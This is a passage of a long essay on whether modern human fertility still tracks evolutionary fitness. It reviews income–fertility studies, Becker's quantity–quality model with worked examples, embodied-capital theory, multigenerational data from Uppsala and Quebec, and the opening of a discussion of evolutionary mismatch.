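*Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans* (Nettle and Pollet, 2008) uses data from a study that has followed people born in Britain during one week of March 1958. Men with higher incomes had more children by their mid-forties, mainly because fewer of them were childless. Women with higher incomes had fewer children. Nettle and Pollet also compared the British men with men in seven other societies. The link between wealth and number of children was weakest in industrial countries and strongest in societies where rich men often had several wives. Even the weakest links were at least as strong as those that biologists typically measure between traits and reproduction in wild animals.

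### The Swedish registers

Surveys are not fully reliable, especially for men, who may not know of all their children or may not report them. Swedish population registers link fathers to more than 99 per cent of births, and researchers can combine them with decades of tax records. A doctor earns far more at 50 than at 25, and a mother's pay often dips while her children are small, so a single year's income can put either of them in the wrong income group. Kolk avoided this problem by using the Swedish records to add up each person's income between the ages of 20 and 60.

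Among men born between 1940 and 1970, the number of children rose with each step up the scale of accumulated income in every cohort. Women with higher incomes had fewer children in the oldest cohorts, but the relation gradually became positive. Much of this change came from women with very low lifetime incomes, who had few children in the later cohorts. Childless men and women had accumulated much less income than parents, and the people with the highest incomes tended to have two to four children.

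Kolk and Barclay studied men born between 1951 and 1967 who had taken army intelligence tests at ages 17 to 20. Test scores, education, income, marriage and number of children were all positively correlated. Income explained only part of the link between test scores and number of children, while marriage explained much of it. Men with low scores or low incomes were far more likely to be childless. The pattern also held when comparing brothers, so it doesn't simply reflect the families they grew up in.

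None of this establishes that extra money makes Swedes have more children. Poor health can keep a man from both well-paid work and marriage, which would produce the same pattern even if income had no effect. Fatherhood may also raise income, because fathers work more hours or their employers treat them better. Disposable income includes state benefits paid to parents, and the relation with children is weaker for earnings alone. Vining's problem, however, depends more on the direction of the relation than on its cause. If successful people have more children than unsuccessful people, for whatever reason, then the link between status and reproduction has not been lost in the way he described.

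It is unclear how far this pattern extends beyond Scandinavia. Researchers have found a similar pattern for intelligence among Norwegian men, but most studies in the United States still find that more educated people, particularly women, have fewer children. Sweden also subsidises childcare and pays parental leave in proportion to earlier earnings, so people there give up less by having children, and parents who earned more before the birth receive more. Elsewhere, differences between classes may be shrinking because births are now falling fastest among poorer and less educated women, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find, and not because the well-off are having more children.

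Rich Swedes are not having fewer children than poor Swedes, which removes the strongest version of the puzzle for at least one country. If their children have families at similar rates, their genetic share is growing. But Swedish men in Kolk and Barclay's cohorts had about 1.8 children on average, which is below replacement level. The better-off have more children largely because fewer of them are childless and more of them have a second, third or fourth child. Most of them could have supported more, and in a population that averages 1.8, even one additional child would have raised their relative fitness considerably, unless it harmed the prospects of their other children. Swedes now in their thirties may have even smaller families, since the country's TFR fell to 1.43 in 2024, although part of that fall could again be due to people delaying births.

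## Why parents might choose fewer children: trade-offs between number and investment

In 1960, when most economists regarded family size as outside their subject, Gary Becker proposed an explanation for why people who could afford more children stop at one or two. Doepke (2014), in *Gary Becker on the Quantity and Quality of Children*, explains that Becker took tastes as fixed and looked for the cause in incomes and costs. His explanation therefore does not assume that people care less about children than their ancestors did, though many observers had interpreted falling births amid rising incomes that way.

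Becker compared children to cars and houses. When households get richer, they usually buy better cars rather than many more of them. He suggested that parents likewise use extra income mostly to spend more on each child, and only a little to have more children. He called this spending "quality", meaning things like separate bedrooms, nursery school, music lessons and private college, not a child's worth. The choice between having more children and spending more on each is the quantity–quality trade-off.

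### How number and quality raise each other's price

Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, turned the comparison into a model. Parents get satisfaction, which economists call utility, from the number of children n, the quality q of each child (the same for all of them) and their other consumption y. Their budget is

I = nqπ + yπ_y

where I is income, π is the price of one unit of quality for one child and π_y is the price of other goods. The budget contains the product nq because parents pay for quality once per child. One more child therefore costs qπ, and one more unit of quality for all the children costs nπ. Economists call these amounts shadow prices, since they are what a particular family would really have to pay, although no shop displays them.

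Suppose each unit of quality per child costs 1 (π = 1) and a couple has two children of quality 10. A third child of the same quality would cost 10. Raising every child's quality from 10 to 15 would also cost 10, but it would cost 30 if the couple had six children. Another child therefore costs more when parents spend a lot on each child, and improving quality costs less when they have few children. Lam (2003) points out in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility* that a couple who wanted to double both number and quality would need four times the money.

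Because of this interaction, parents may have fewer children when their income rises. Becker and Lewis consider parents who would want the same number of children as before if their income rose and all shadow prices stayed the same. These parents spend the extra income on quality and other goods. But higher quality raises the price of a child, qπ, relative to the prices of quality and other goods, so they have fewer children. Having fewer children lowers the price of quality, so they buy still more of it. A modest initial change can therefore lead to a large fall in births and a large rise in spending per child.

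The result depends on parents' demand for quality rising faster with income than their demand for number. Becker and Lewis thought this plausible but did not derive it from more basic assumptions.

### A worked example

A later version of the model has an exact solution. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Fertility*, take it from de la Croix and Doepke (2003), in *Inequality and Growth*. In simplified notation, parents choose their own consumption c, the number of children n and the schooling they buy for each child e. They maximize

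ln c + γ ln n + γη ln(e + a)

within the budget

c + n(e + k) = I

Here γ is the weight that parents give to children relative to their own consumption, and k is the cost of raising a child before any spending on schooling. The abilities a child has even without schooling paid for by the parents, such as a capacity for physical work, are represented by a. The return to schooling, η, is how strongly a child's later productivity rises with what the parents spend on it. Because of the logarithms, each additional unit of anything adds less utility than the one before.

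Parents can spend money on children in two ways. An extra unit of schooling for every child costs n and adds γη/(e + a) to utility. An extra child costs e + k and adds γ/n. The parents have made the best choice when a unit of money buys the same gain either way:

γη/[n(e + a)] = γ/[n(e + k)]

Both γ and n cancel, which leaves η(e + k) = e + a, or

e = (ηk − a)/(1 − η)

With logarithmic utility, parents also spend γ times as much on their children as on themselves, which is a share γ/(1 + γ) of their income. Dividing that sum by the cost of one child gives the number of children:

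n = γI/[(1 + γ)(e + k)]

The table uses I = 100, γ = 0.5, k = 8 and a = 2, and raises only the return to schooling.

| Return to schooling (η) | Schooling per child (e) | Full cost per child (e + k) | Children (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 20 | 1.7 |

In every row, these parents spend a third of their income on children, and γ stays the same. The number of children falls by 60 per cent because schooling has become a better investment, which leads parents to spend more on each child. However, η is part of the utility formula, so the same algebra would describe parents who had simply come to value educated children more. Distinguishing the two explanations requires separate evidence of how much schooling raises income. Some exists, at least for the recent past, since the link between education and income in the United States grew stronger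 in the late twentieth century.

Extra income alone has the opposite effect in this example. If I doubles and nothing else changes, the parents in the middle row have 5.6 children instead of 2.8. Doepke and colleagues report that studies isolating the effect of a rise in the father's income usually find that it increases births in real families too.

The result changes when raising a child takes time as well as money. Suppose each child takes 8 per cent of a parent's working time, so that k is 8 for someone who can earn 100, and η is still 0.5. A parent who can earn 50 then has 4.2 children and buys them no schooling. One who can earn 100 has 2.8 children and buys 4 units of schooling for each, and one who can earn 200 has 2.4 and buys 12 units for each. Higher earners have fewer children because their time is worth more while the price of schooling is the same for everyone.

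That explanation works for rich and poor families within one country, but not for a whole country growing richer. Teachers' wages rise along with everyone else's, so schooling becomes more expensive too. Doepke and colleagues show that parents in the model would then choose the same number of children and the same schooling as before. The model can explain a fall in births over time only if the return to schooling rises with economic growth. It may well have risen, as industry came to need more skilled workers. But if the trade-off were driving births, parents during the baby boom should have invested less in each child. There is little evidence that they did, and years of schooling rose.

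### The cost of a mother's time

Mothers have usually supplied most of the time that children need, so a woman's wage affects births differently from her husband's. Doepke and colleagues set schooling aside and consider a couple in which the wife earns less and therefore does all the childcare. If each child takes a share φ of her working time, the couple's best number of children is

n = [γ/(1 + γ)] × (1/φ) × (1 + w_m/w_f)

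where w_m and w_f are the husband's and wife's wages. A rise in his wage makes the couple richer without making children more expensive. A rise in hers also makes them richer, but it raises the price of every child by the pay she gives up, and this second effect is the larger.

American women working full time earned less than half as much as men around 1890 and about four-fifths as much by 2018. In the formula, raising women's relative pay from a half to four-fifths reduces the last bracket from 3 to 2.25, which lowers births by a quarter. American births have fallen by more than half since 1900, so even if the model were exactly right, the narrower pay gap would account for only part of the fall.

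Lam tested the idea with large household surveys from Brazil in 1984 and from black South Africans in the late 1990s. Brazilian women with eight years of schooling had over three fewer births than women with none, and in South Africa the difference was about three-quarters of a birth. Among women in paid work, those with eight years of schooling earned about three times as much as those with none. Yet only about a third of women at either level of schooling had jobs, though the better-educated should have been more likely to work if women were having fewer children because their time had become too valuable to spend at home. Employment rose steeply only among women with more than eight years of schooling.

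Lam thinks education made these women better at raising healthy, educated children as well as more productive at work, so they had fewer children and invested more in each. Becker and Lewis had predicted this response, because education lowers the cost of investing in children, parents then invest more in each child, and each additional child therefore costs more. The children's schooling is consistent with this explanation. Brazilian 15-year-olds whose mothers had 12 years of schooling were about four grades ahead of those whose mothers had none, and the gap in South Africa was about two grades. However, the surveys compare different women at one time, and women who stayed at school longer probably differed in other ways too. The link between schooling and births weakened but remained substantial when Lam and his co-authors controlled for region and for the husband's schooling and income.

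Until the 1980s, rich countries where more women had jobs had fewer births, but now such countries tend to have more. Doepke and colleagues attribute this reversal to differences in how easily women can combine a job with children. If a nursery or the father looks after a child, the cost of having that child depends less directly on the mother's wage. Fertility is lower in countries where fathers do little of the childcare. Mothers still give up earnings when they spend time on childcare, but much of the difference in fertility between rich countries now comes from how much of the mother's time a child requires.

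### Do extra siblings reduce schooling?

The trade-off also implies that having twins should reduce what parents spend on each child, which researchers can test more directly. Suppose the parents in the worked example with η at 0.5 have one child and plan a second. With two children, they would spend 6.8 on schooling for each. If the second pregnancy produces twins, they can afford only 3.5 for each of the three children, which would lower each child's later productivity by about a fifth.

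Comparing children from large and small families cannot show whether having more children reduces what parents invest in each, because the parents differ too. Twin births are closer to an experiment, since few parents can foresee them. Researchers compare firstborn children whose mothers then had twins with firstborns whose mothers then had a single baby, and any difference in schooling should reflect the extra sibling. Another method uses the sex of the first two children, which is a matter of chance in most places. Parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to try for a third child than parents of one of each.

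Black, Devereux and Salvanes found little or no effect of family size on education in Norway, and Angrist, Lavy and Schlosser found the same in Israel. According to Doepke, similar studies in developing countries found a trade-off, including one by Rosenzweig and Zhang that used Chinese twins. He thinks this difference between rich and poor countries is unsurprising because Norwegian schools are free and Norwegian children are not allowed to work full time, so parents gain nothing by taking a child out of school when another is born. Where schooling costs money and children can earn, a larger family may have to send some of them to work. In later research on the United States, de la Croix and Doepke found signs of the trade-off only among parents who paid for private schools.

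These experiments have biases of their own. *The Twin Instrument* argues that healthy mothers are more likely to carry twins to term and also tend to have children who do better. Families with twins would then have had more successful children anyway, which hides some of the harm done by the extra sibling. *The quantity–quality fertility–education trade-off* (Liu, 2015) describes a bias in the opposite direction. Parents can save for a planned child, so it reduces spending on the others by less than an unexpected twin does.

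China's one-child policy kept some couples from having as many children as they wanted. *Rationed Fertility* combines the policy with twin births to explain why studies disagree. An unplanned child who takes a family away from its preferred size acts like a loss of income, so the effect on the other children depends on how many children the parents had and how many they wanted. By that reasoning, twins could be a setback for a couple who wanted one child but welcome to a couple who wanted two.

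The null results from Norway and Israel are hard to reconcile with a fall of a fifth. They are strong evidence that parents in countries with good free schools do not protect their children's education by stopping at two. Parents may still stop at two because they value things that school records do not measure, such as a larger home or their own time, or because they overestimate the costs. Doepke and colleagues conclude that the trade-off still helps to explain family size in poorer countries but no longer accounts for most of the differences within and between rich ones. South Korea, like Sweden, is an exception to the usual pattern of richer families having fewer children. Hannusch and Yum (2026) note in *Economic Theories of Fertility Choice* that families with higher incomes there have more.

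### Embodied capital

Economists take parents' wish for both number and quality of children as given, while anthropologists led by Hillard Kaplan have tried to explain where it came from. *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility* (Kaplan and Lancaster, 2003) treats growth and learning as investments in embodied capital, meaning the strength, skill and knowledge a person builds up. With limited resources, parents can raise many children with little embodied capital or fewer children with more.

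The theory starts from a difference between human and chimpanzee diets. Chimpanzees eat mostly foods that are easy to collect, and their young feed themselves from about the age of six. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, point out that human hunter-gatherers live almost entirely on foods they have to hunt or extract, such as game and roots. These foods are nutritious, but learning to get them takes years. Children in these societies eat more than they produce until their late teens or early adulthood, and people don't reach their peak at the hardest kinds of foraging until their mid-thirties. Parents and grandparents provide the rest of the children's food. Human childhood could become this long only because skilled adults produced enough surplus to support it.

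How much parents should invest depends on local conditions. A child sent to pick fruit brings home food today but loses time for learning to hunt, which yields almost no food at first but a great deal later. Among the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania, children produce far more food when fruit is in season, and Meriam children on reef islands between Australia and New Guinea gather shellfish and small fish. !Kung parents consciously weigh the dangers their children face when foraging. Kaplan and colleagues argue that selection favoured parents who noticed such differences and supported their children for longer where skill brought greater returns.

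When a family did well, more births followed without the parents having to plan them. Breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, and a woman conceives more easily when she is well fed and not overworked. A family with more food could therefore wean earlier and have its next child sooner, while a family that supported its children for longer had less food to spare and longer gaps between births. Because almost all wealth was food, either eaten or stored as fat, people who tried to produce as much as possible over their lives also tended to leave the most descendants, so the wish to provide well for one's family was a proxy motive for reproduction.

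Two changes broke this connection. First, people began to hold wealth outside their bodies, in forms such as land, cattle and money. A woman who eats more may conceive sooner, but a larger bank balance does not have that effect on her body. Second, the return on skill rose. Industrial employers paid more for educated workers, and better public health meant that a child was more likely to live long enough to make years of schooling worthwhile. Parents now decided how many children they could afford to educate and used contraception to avoid having more. In Kaplan and colleagues' account, parents' old response to returns on skill had become an evolutionary mismatch.

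Wealth outside the body cannot by itself have broken the link between being richer and having more children. Farmers and herders have owned land and cattle for thousands of years, and the richer among them usually had more children. Dividing an inheritance could hurt the heirs. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder describe a study of rural Ethiopia in which men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where families passed on land, but not where the government had redistributed it. Yet parents in such societies generally did not limit births. They more often favoured one heir and had extra children in case he died. So the theory depends mainly on the rise in the return to schooling.

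Lower mortality is a similarly limited explanation. Parents who want four surviving children need five births if a fifth of all children die, and four if none do. Hannusch and Yum show that in a simple model of this kind, births fall as survival improves but the number of surviving children stays the same, whereas in reality that number has fallen too. Kaplan and colleagues argue that lower mortality also made investment in each child more worthwhile.

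The theory offers a reason why the rich were the first to have fewer children. Their children were less likely to die, and educated parents could teach more effectively, so they gained more from investing in schooling. As public schools and health care improved, the return on schooling rose for everyone else, and class differences in family size should have narrowed. Wealthier parents would still invest more in each child, but could afford as many children as poorer parents. This prediction fits the Swedish register data fairly well. To explain why fertility falls below two children, Kaplan and colleagues add that education and the search for a suitable partner delay childbearing until some people can no longer have all the children they want.

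They tested their ideas against a national American survey and interviews with men in Albuquerque, but acknowledged that the results were not definitive, partly because they had done some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses. Lam objects more generally that if evolved preferences can misfire in new conditions, the theory can fit almost any relation between income and family size after the fact. The theory would be more convincing if someone could measure how foragers respond to returns on skill and then use that to predict family size in a modern population.

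### Maximizing utility or fitness

Lam makes a similar complaint about the economists' model. If Italian women were having six children each, economists could explain that just as easily by supposing that Italians had used their higher incomes to have larger families. It rules out only a fall in both the number and the quality of children when income or schooling rises. The model treats small families as the best choice by the parents' own standards, so it has no implications for how many descendants they will leave.

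In biologists' models, parents maximize fitness, so the quality of children matters only if it helps them survive and reproduce, and parents have fewer children only when this leaves them more descendants in later generations. Becker himself suggested in later work that having fewer children could increase a couple's share of the next generation if it made each child sufficiently more likely to survive and reproduce.

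Lam doubts that this could work today. Parents who have four children, each of whom has four, end up with 16 grandchildren. To match that, parents with two children would need each of them to have eight. But those two would be well educated and would face the same high returns to schooling that persuaded their parents to have a small family, so they would presumably have two children each as well. Catching up would then be even harder, because each of the four grandchildren would need 16 children to match the larger family's 64 great-grandchildren. Lam concludes that modern small families are very unlikely to maximize fitness, and the Albuquerque men with the most children did have the most grandchildren.

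Kaplan and colleagues' theory is about what selection favoured among foragers. They think parents today still respond to returns on skill but no longer use the gains to have more children, and they do not expect small families to leave more descendants. On their account, claim (b) is true of modern parents, even though the psychology behind their choices was once good for fitness.

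## Checking whether small families leave more descendants later

Lam's arithmetic covers only three generations of descendants, and the benefits of small families may take longer to appear. Two children with a good education and an inheritance may have children who marry more easily, can afford larger families and survive hard times more often. If the advantage lasts, their line could overtake one that started with twice as many people. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that many evolutionary demographers have argued that the modern fall in births may be adaptive (good for fitness) in this way if the economic rewards are substantial. If they are right, claim (b) is false, even though people have far fewer children than they could support.

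In *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, Collins separates two trade-offs that people often treat as one. Having more children may leave less schooling and money for each, and it may also lead to fewer births in later generations. Parents can face the first trade-off without the second. Investing more in each child raises fitness only if some descendants use the advantage to have more children. A family that raises two well-educated children in every generation may get steadily richer without growing in number.

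Suppose one couple has two children and another has three, and every descendant of the smaller family has 10 per cent more children than every descendant of the larger one. For every three grandchildren in the larger family, the smaller family has 2.2. It gets ahead only in the fifth generation after the children (2 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 3.2), some 150 years later, so counting only grandchildren would give the wrong answer. But if the advantage halves in each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the smaller family never has more than about 2.4 descendants for every three in the larger one. A good test therefore has to establish whether the descendants of small families have more children, and whether the difference lasts.

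### How wealth might turn into descendants

Stulp and colleagues note that many early studies of whether low fertility could be adaptive in the long run were theoretical and did not examine people's actual behavior, citing Rogers, Mace, Boone and Kessler, and Hill and Reeve. These models differ in how money or status eventually produces more descendants, so they predict different patterns in the records.

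Rogers and Mace considered inherited wealth. If a herder divides 60 cattle between two sons, each gets 30, perhaps enough to marry and feed a family. Six sons would get ten each, and some might never marry. Parents then have the most long-term descendants with an intermediate number of children. For the theory to explain modern families, that number has to be near two, about the number of children people now have.

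Hill and Reeve described "snowballing resource games", in which a family that wins resources in one generation can equip its children better for the next contest. Because the rewards go to whoever is ahead, parents have to spend more on each child whenever other parents do, and families generally get smaller. This version also predicts a hump, and it implies that a family's lead grows from one generation to the next and that children who fall behind are less likely to marry. *The legacy of privilege* reports something similar in spotted hyenas, among which inherited rank widens differences in reproduction over the generations.

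Boone and Kessler thought that high-status families might have fewer children in ordinary times but leave more descendants in the long run, because their status made them much more likely to survive rare disasters such as famines, epidemics or wars. Records from an ordinary century would then show no hump, because large families do better until a disaster comes. That makes this version hard to refute, but the disaster would have to be extremely selective. If couples in one line have three children in every generation and couples in another have two, the first line is 38 times as large after nine generations (1.5⁹ ≈ 38). Members of the smaller line would have to be 38 times as likely to survive a disaster to make the two lines equal.

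A more modest version of the idea is that parents try above all to avoid leaving no surviving descendants. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* reports that in Finland this stayed rare while families shrank and women began having children later. Suppose each child's death is independent of the others. If 30 per cent of children die before adulthood, a mother of five has about one chance in 400 of losing them all (0.3⁵). If only 1 per cent die, a mother of two has one chance in 10,000 of losing both. Better survival therefore explains why it became safe to stop at two, but not why two children would lead to more descendants than three, unless the third harms the prospects of the others.

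### The men of Albuquerque

In an early test, Kaplan and colleagues interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993 and gave 1,325 of them a longer interview. If small families led to more descendants within two generations, men with a moderate number of children should have had the most grandchildren. Kaplan and Lancaster report that men with more than 12 children had the most grandchildren, although the most common number of children was two.

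Few men have more than 12 children, so the top of that range must depend on a handful of cases. The children's outcomes are more informative. Those from large families earned less as adults but had no fewer children themselves, so their parents did not end up with fewer grandchildren. With each additional child a man had with his current partner, the odds that he would contribute to a child's college costs fell by about a fifth. The number of full siblings made no clear difference to whether the child went to college.

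A count of grandchildren would miss an advantage that took five generations to build up. But the children of small families did not have more children than the children of larger families did, so later generations had no early advantage to build on. Kaplan and Lancaster cite similar results from Mueller (2001), based on several datasets from Europe and the United States.

### The Uppsala cohort

A much stronger test comes from a Swedish study, *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012), which began with 14,192 babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The hospital handled about three-quarters of births in the city and half of those in the surrounding countryside. Goodman and colleagues traced 98 per cent of the babies through parish archives, left out 139 who later emigrated for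 good, and used a national register to link the remaining 13,672 to all their biological descendants born by the end of 2009. By then, all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born, along with many of the great-grandchildren.

This design avoided some weaknesses of earlier work. Goodman and colleagues point out that Kaplan's group recruited its Albuquerque men at service stations, although Kaplan's group regarded the sample as representative of the city. Mueller relied on American military personnel and German physicians. The Uppsala cohort included both sexes and was typical of Sweden in infant mortality and family size.

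The hospital and census records also contained the occupation of the household head and the number of children in the family where each baby grew up. This let Goodman and colleagues check separately how the size of the family a person came from affected that person's life and descendants, and how the number of children a person had affected the number of descendants in later generations.

The table shows the results on the first question for the cohort members themselves, as differences in standard deviations. About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The estimates in each column account for the factor in the other column, and for circumstances such as birth weight and the mother's age.

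| Outcome for cohort members | From a family of 7 or more children, compared with 1–2 | Unskilled manual home, compared with a higher white-collar home |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Entering university | −0.96 | −1.41 |
| Family income | −0.21 | −0.77 |
| Number of children | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| Number of grandchildren | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| Great-grandchildren born by 2009 | +0.24 | +0.20 |
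| Estimated long-term fitness | +0.12 | −0.10 |

People from large families did worse at school and earned less, but had slightly more descendants. Their parents' class mattered a great deal for their education but only a little for their reproduction. Together, the recorded circumstances of birth explained less than 2 per cent of the differences in estimated long-term fitness.

The economic benefits of a small family were greatest for families that were already well off, and they still showed in the schooling and income of the cohort's grandchildren. At least half of each effect on later generations came through the social position of the generations in between, as one would expect if parents pass advantages on. But the benefits faded with each generation instead of building up. The size of the family in which a cohort member grew up explained 2.0 per cent of the differences in cohort members'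 education, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

The adaptive theories had their strongest support in the cohort's own generation. Men from high-status homes had more children, mostly because fewer of them were childless, and the gain from high status was larger for people from small families. But the next generation in these high-status families had no more children than anyone else. In later generations, coming from a small family did not improve the chances of surviving to 16 or marrying by 40.

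Incomplete records can make counts of great-grandchildren misleading. People from unskilled homes had fewer children and grandchildren than people from higher white-collar homes, but more great-grandchildren by 2009, because they and their descendants had children earlier. Cohort members from low-status homes had their first child at 25.8 on average, compared with 27.2 for those from high-status homes, and there was a similar gap in the next generation. The high-status lines were still having children when the records stopped.

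### A straight line instead of a hump

For the second question, Goodman and colleagues needed a measure that combined several overlapping generations, so they used reproductive value. They estimated each living descendant's future births from that person's age, sex and existing children.

Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, for people from high-status and low-status homes alike, and did not level off even for the largest families. The counts of grandchildren and great-grandchildren rose in the same way. Since people without children scored zero, a straight line means that someone with four children had about twice the estimated fitness of someone with two. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, or 2.3 if they had any, and Goodman and colleagues conclude that the number that would have maximized fitness was far higher.

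The number of children had a correlation of 0.84 with estimated fitness, where 1 would be a perfect match, and explained 71 per cent of the differences in fitness. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the two averages imply that about a quarter of the cohort had no children, including those who died young, and so scored zero on both measures. The number of grandchildren had a higher correlation, 0.97, and explained 94 per cent. The correlation for great-grandchildren was only 0.73, because so many had yet to be born.

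People from large and small families in Uppsala had about the same number of children on average, and those from large families had slightly more. A Swedish couple's number of children is therefore a fair guide to its long-term genetic success, so researchers can estimate that success without tracking descendants for a century.

### Ways the Uppsala result could mislead

The cohort comes from one part of Sweden, which has an unusually strong welfare state and low inequality. Goodman and colleagues suggest that small families may bring larger economic gains elsewhere. In a country where parents pay for good schools and a poor education greatly reduces a person's chances of marrying, those gains might also affect how many children people have. The American results show no such effect, but the Albuquerque records were less complete.

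Goodman and colleagues also had no genetic data, so they could not tell whether any gene variants were spreading as a result. That hardly affects claim (b), since a child or grandchild carries a known average share of an ancestor's genes. A more serious problem is that the fitness estimate includes a forecast. It assumes that 2009 birth and death rates will continue, and that rich and poor descendants of the same age and sex, with the same number of children, have the same expected number of future births. If wealthy lines began to have much larger families after 2009, the estimate would not reflect that.

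Counting descendants also leaves out help given to relatives. But where nearly all children survive, a childless aunt's money and time seldom save a niece's or nephew's life.

The most serious objection is that the comparison was observational. People who had four children probably differed from those who had two. They may have been healthier, or they may have passed on a liking for large families, which would offset some of the harm to their children from having less money spent on them. A couple who would rather have two might gain fewer descendants from a third and fourth child than the straight line suggests.

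By Lam's arithmetic, though, the hidden harm would have to be enormous for a family size near two to leave the most descendants. It is hard to see how unmeasured differences between parents could hide so large an effect and still leave the line straight, especially since Goodman and colleagues allowed for social position.

### Family trees from before the transition

*Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity* (Galor and Klemp, 2019) found that couples with a moderate biological capacity to have children, or fecundity, left the most descendants in the long run. The study used a reconstructed family tree of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. It measured fecundity by the time from marriage to first birth, which reflects couples' preferences less than family size does because they could not easily choose it. An earlier version of the work,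 *Be Fruitful and Multiply?* (Galor and Klemp, 2014), traced the descendants of early settlers over four generations.

Couples who conceived soon after marriage had more surviving children, but the University of Copenhagen's *Those with moderate fecundity has been given an evolutionary upper hand* reports that couples with moderate fecundity had fewer children and more surviving descendants in later generations. The adaptive theories predict this pattern, and the study's design deals with one of the main weaknesses of the Uppsala comparison. The finding does not show that two children was ever the best number, because settlers had no reliable contraception and even couples who were slow to conceive would usually have had large families by modern standards.

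*The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* also concerns Quebec. It counts the children likely to continue the family line and reports that this count closely matched the founders' later success until the end of the nineteenth century. The two findings are compatible if some of the extra children of very fertile couples survived but did not have families of their own.

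Other evidence from before the transition is mixed. Penn and Smith (2006), in *Differential fitness costs of reproduction between the sexes*, studied 21,684 couples in a pre-industrial North American population and found that having children reduced the parents' survival and the quality of their offspring, and that women were harmed more than men. Their findings agree with the results for landless Finns and for Iceland. In the Swiss parishes, however, Young and colleagues found no such harm over about ten generations. Their records cover centuries that must have included epidemics and bad harvests, so they also don't support the idea that small families do better in a crisis. But Young and colleagues measured family size, which depends more on the parents' health and wealth than the interval to a first birth does, so they could have missed a real harm.

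A likely reason a hump could appear in Quebec but not in Uppsala is that money used to affect whether children survived and married. Goodman and colleagues describe Kaplan's view that in rich countries today, nearly all children survive and few adults are too poor to have a family. Extra investment can still raise a child's income, but it can barely improve the child's chances of reproducing. If so, the family size that selection favours rose at about the time actual families were shrinking.

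Claim (b), that human behaviour no longer maximizes fitness, therefore has strong support for modern Sweden and good support for other rich countries. People who had one or two more children than average left more descendants, and later generations did not reverse the difference. To save the adaptive defence, someone would have to show that small families gain their advantage in a disaster that has not yet happened, or after more generations than anyone has followed in a rich country. However, the economic lead of small families had almost vanished by the time of the cohort's grandchildren. Neither possibility would help to explain why some people have no children, because they have no children to invest in.

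## Checking whether old motives misfire in modern conditions

If people in rich countries leave fewer descendants than they could, they may still be following motives that suited their ancestors. As Colleran summarizes this view, the human mind evolved to strive for sex and status, not a particular family size, and two hundred years is too short for selection to adjust it to contraceptives and plentiful resources. Biologists first called this kind of failure "adaptive lag". The term "mismatch" dates only from the late 1980s, according to *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*.

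### What a mismatch explanation has to supply

Calling small families a mismatch explains little by itself. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe the evolved mind as a set of "if–then" rules, such as eating sweet food as soon as one finds it. That rule worked well when sweetness meant ripe fruit. A mismatch exists only when a rule gives bad results because conditions differ from those in which it evolved. They also warn against treating every hardship as a mismatch, since anxiety under threat or stress in a contest can be a sign of a mind working normally.

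Animal examples show how old motives can misfire in modern conditions. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles because the colour and gloss of the glass exaggerate a female's features. Moths that once steered by the moon now circle street lamps. Migrating thrushes fly just as their ancestors did, but now hit windows.

An explanation of small families therefore needs a motive, the conditions in which it led to descendants, a change in those conditions, and a prediction that could prove false. The table lists these for the five most common candidates.

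| Motive | How it used to lead to descendants | What has changed | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual desire | Sex often led to pregnancy | Contraception prevents pregnancy | Births stay high until effective contraceptives arrive |
| Wish for status | Rank brought food, allies and partners | Rivals are countless and rank has no upper limit | People who strive harder leave fewer descendants than similar people who strive less |
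| Wish to be sure of surviving children | Extra births made up for deaths | Very few children die | Births fall once child deaths have fallen |
| Reluctance to have another baby without help | Relatives helped to keep children alive | Many parents raise children largely alone | Parents with more help have more children |
| Wish for company and someone to care for | It drew people to partners and babies | Pets and screens partly satisfy it | People who take up substitutes later have fewer children than similar people who do not |

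### Sex without conception

The popular version of the argument uses only the first row. In this version, evolution gave people a desire for sex, which was enough to produce children until contraception let people have sex without conceiving. Contraception would then be like the thrush's window, since desire and behaviour stay the same and only the result changes.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because births began to fall long before effective contraceptives became available. France's total fertility rate fell from 4.5 to 3.5 between 1760 and 1800, according to UnHerd's *Why have people stopped having children?* (2024). The American decline began around 1800, and several Western countries were below replacement level in the 1930s. The Pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, when the baby boom was still near its height.

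Couples in eighteenth-century France who limited births relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. They accepted less satisfying sex, or none, to avoid another birth, so some motive about family size must have outweighed their desire for sex. People could control births long before they used that control to stop at two children. Sear and colleagues note that contraception and abortion appear throughout recorded history, and they describe Bledsoe's fieldwork in the Gambia, where couples planned carefully to keep births from coming too close together.

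The motive need not have involved a plan. Sear and colleagues also describe Fisher's research on British couples in the early twentieth century. These couples seldom seem to have decided together to limit their families, although British births were falling.

Modern contraceptives still matter because they make it easier to stop having children. Suppose a couple want no more children after 30 and could conceive for another ten years. A method that fails one year in five would give them about two more pregnancies, while a method that fails one year in a hundred would give them about a one in ten chance of having any. The couple want the same thing in both cases, so contraception can explain why people who want to stop now succeed more often, but not why they want to stop. It also hasn't completely separated sex from conception. Sear and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that nearly half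 of pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned.

### Status without a ceiling

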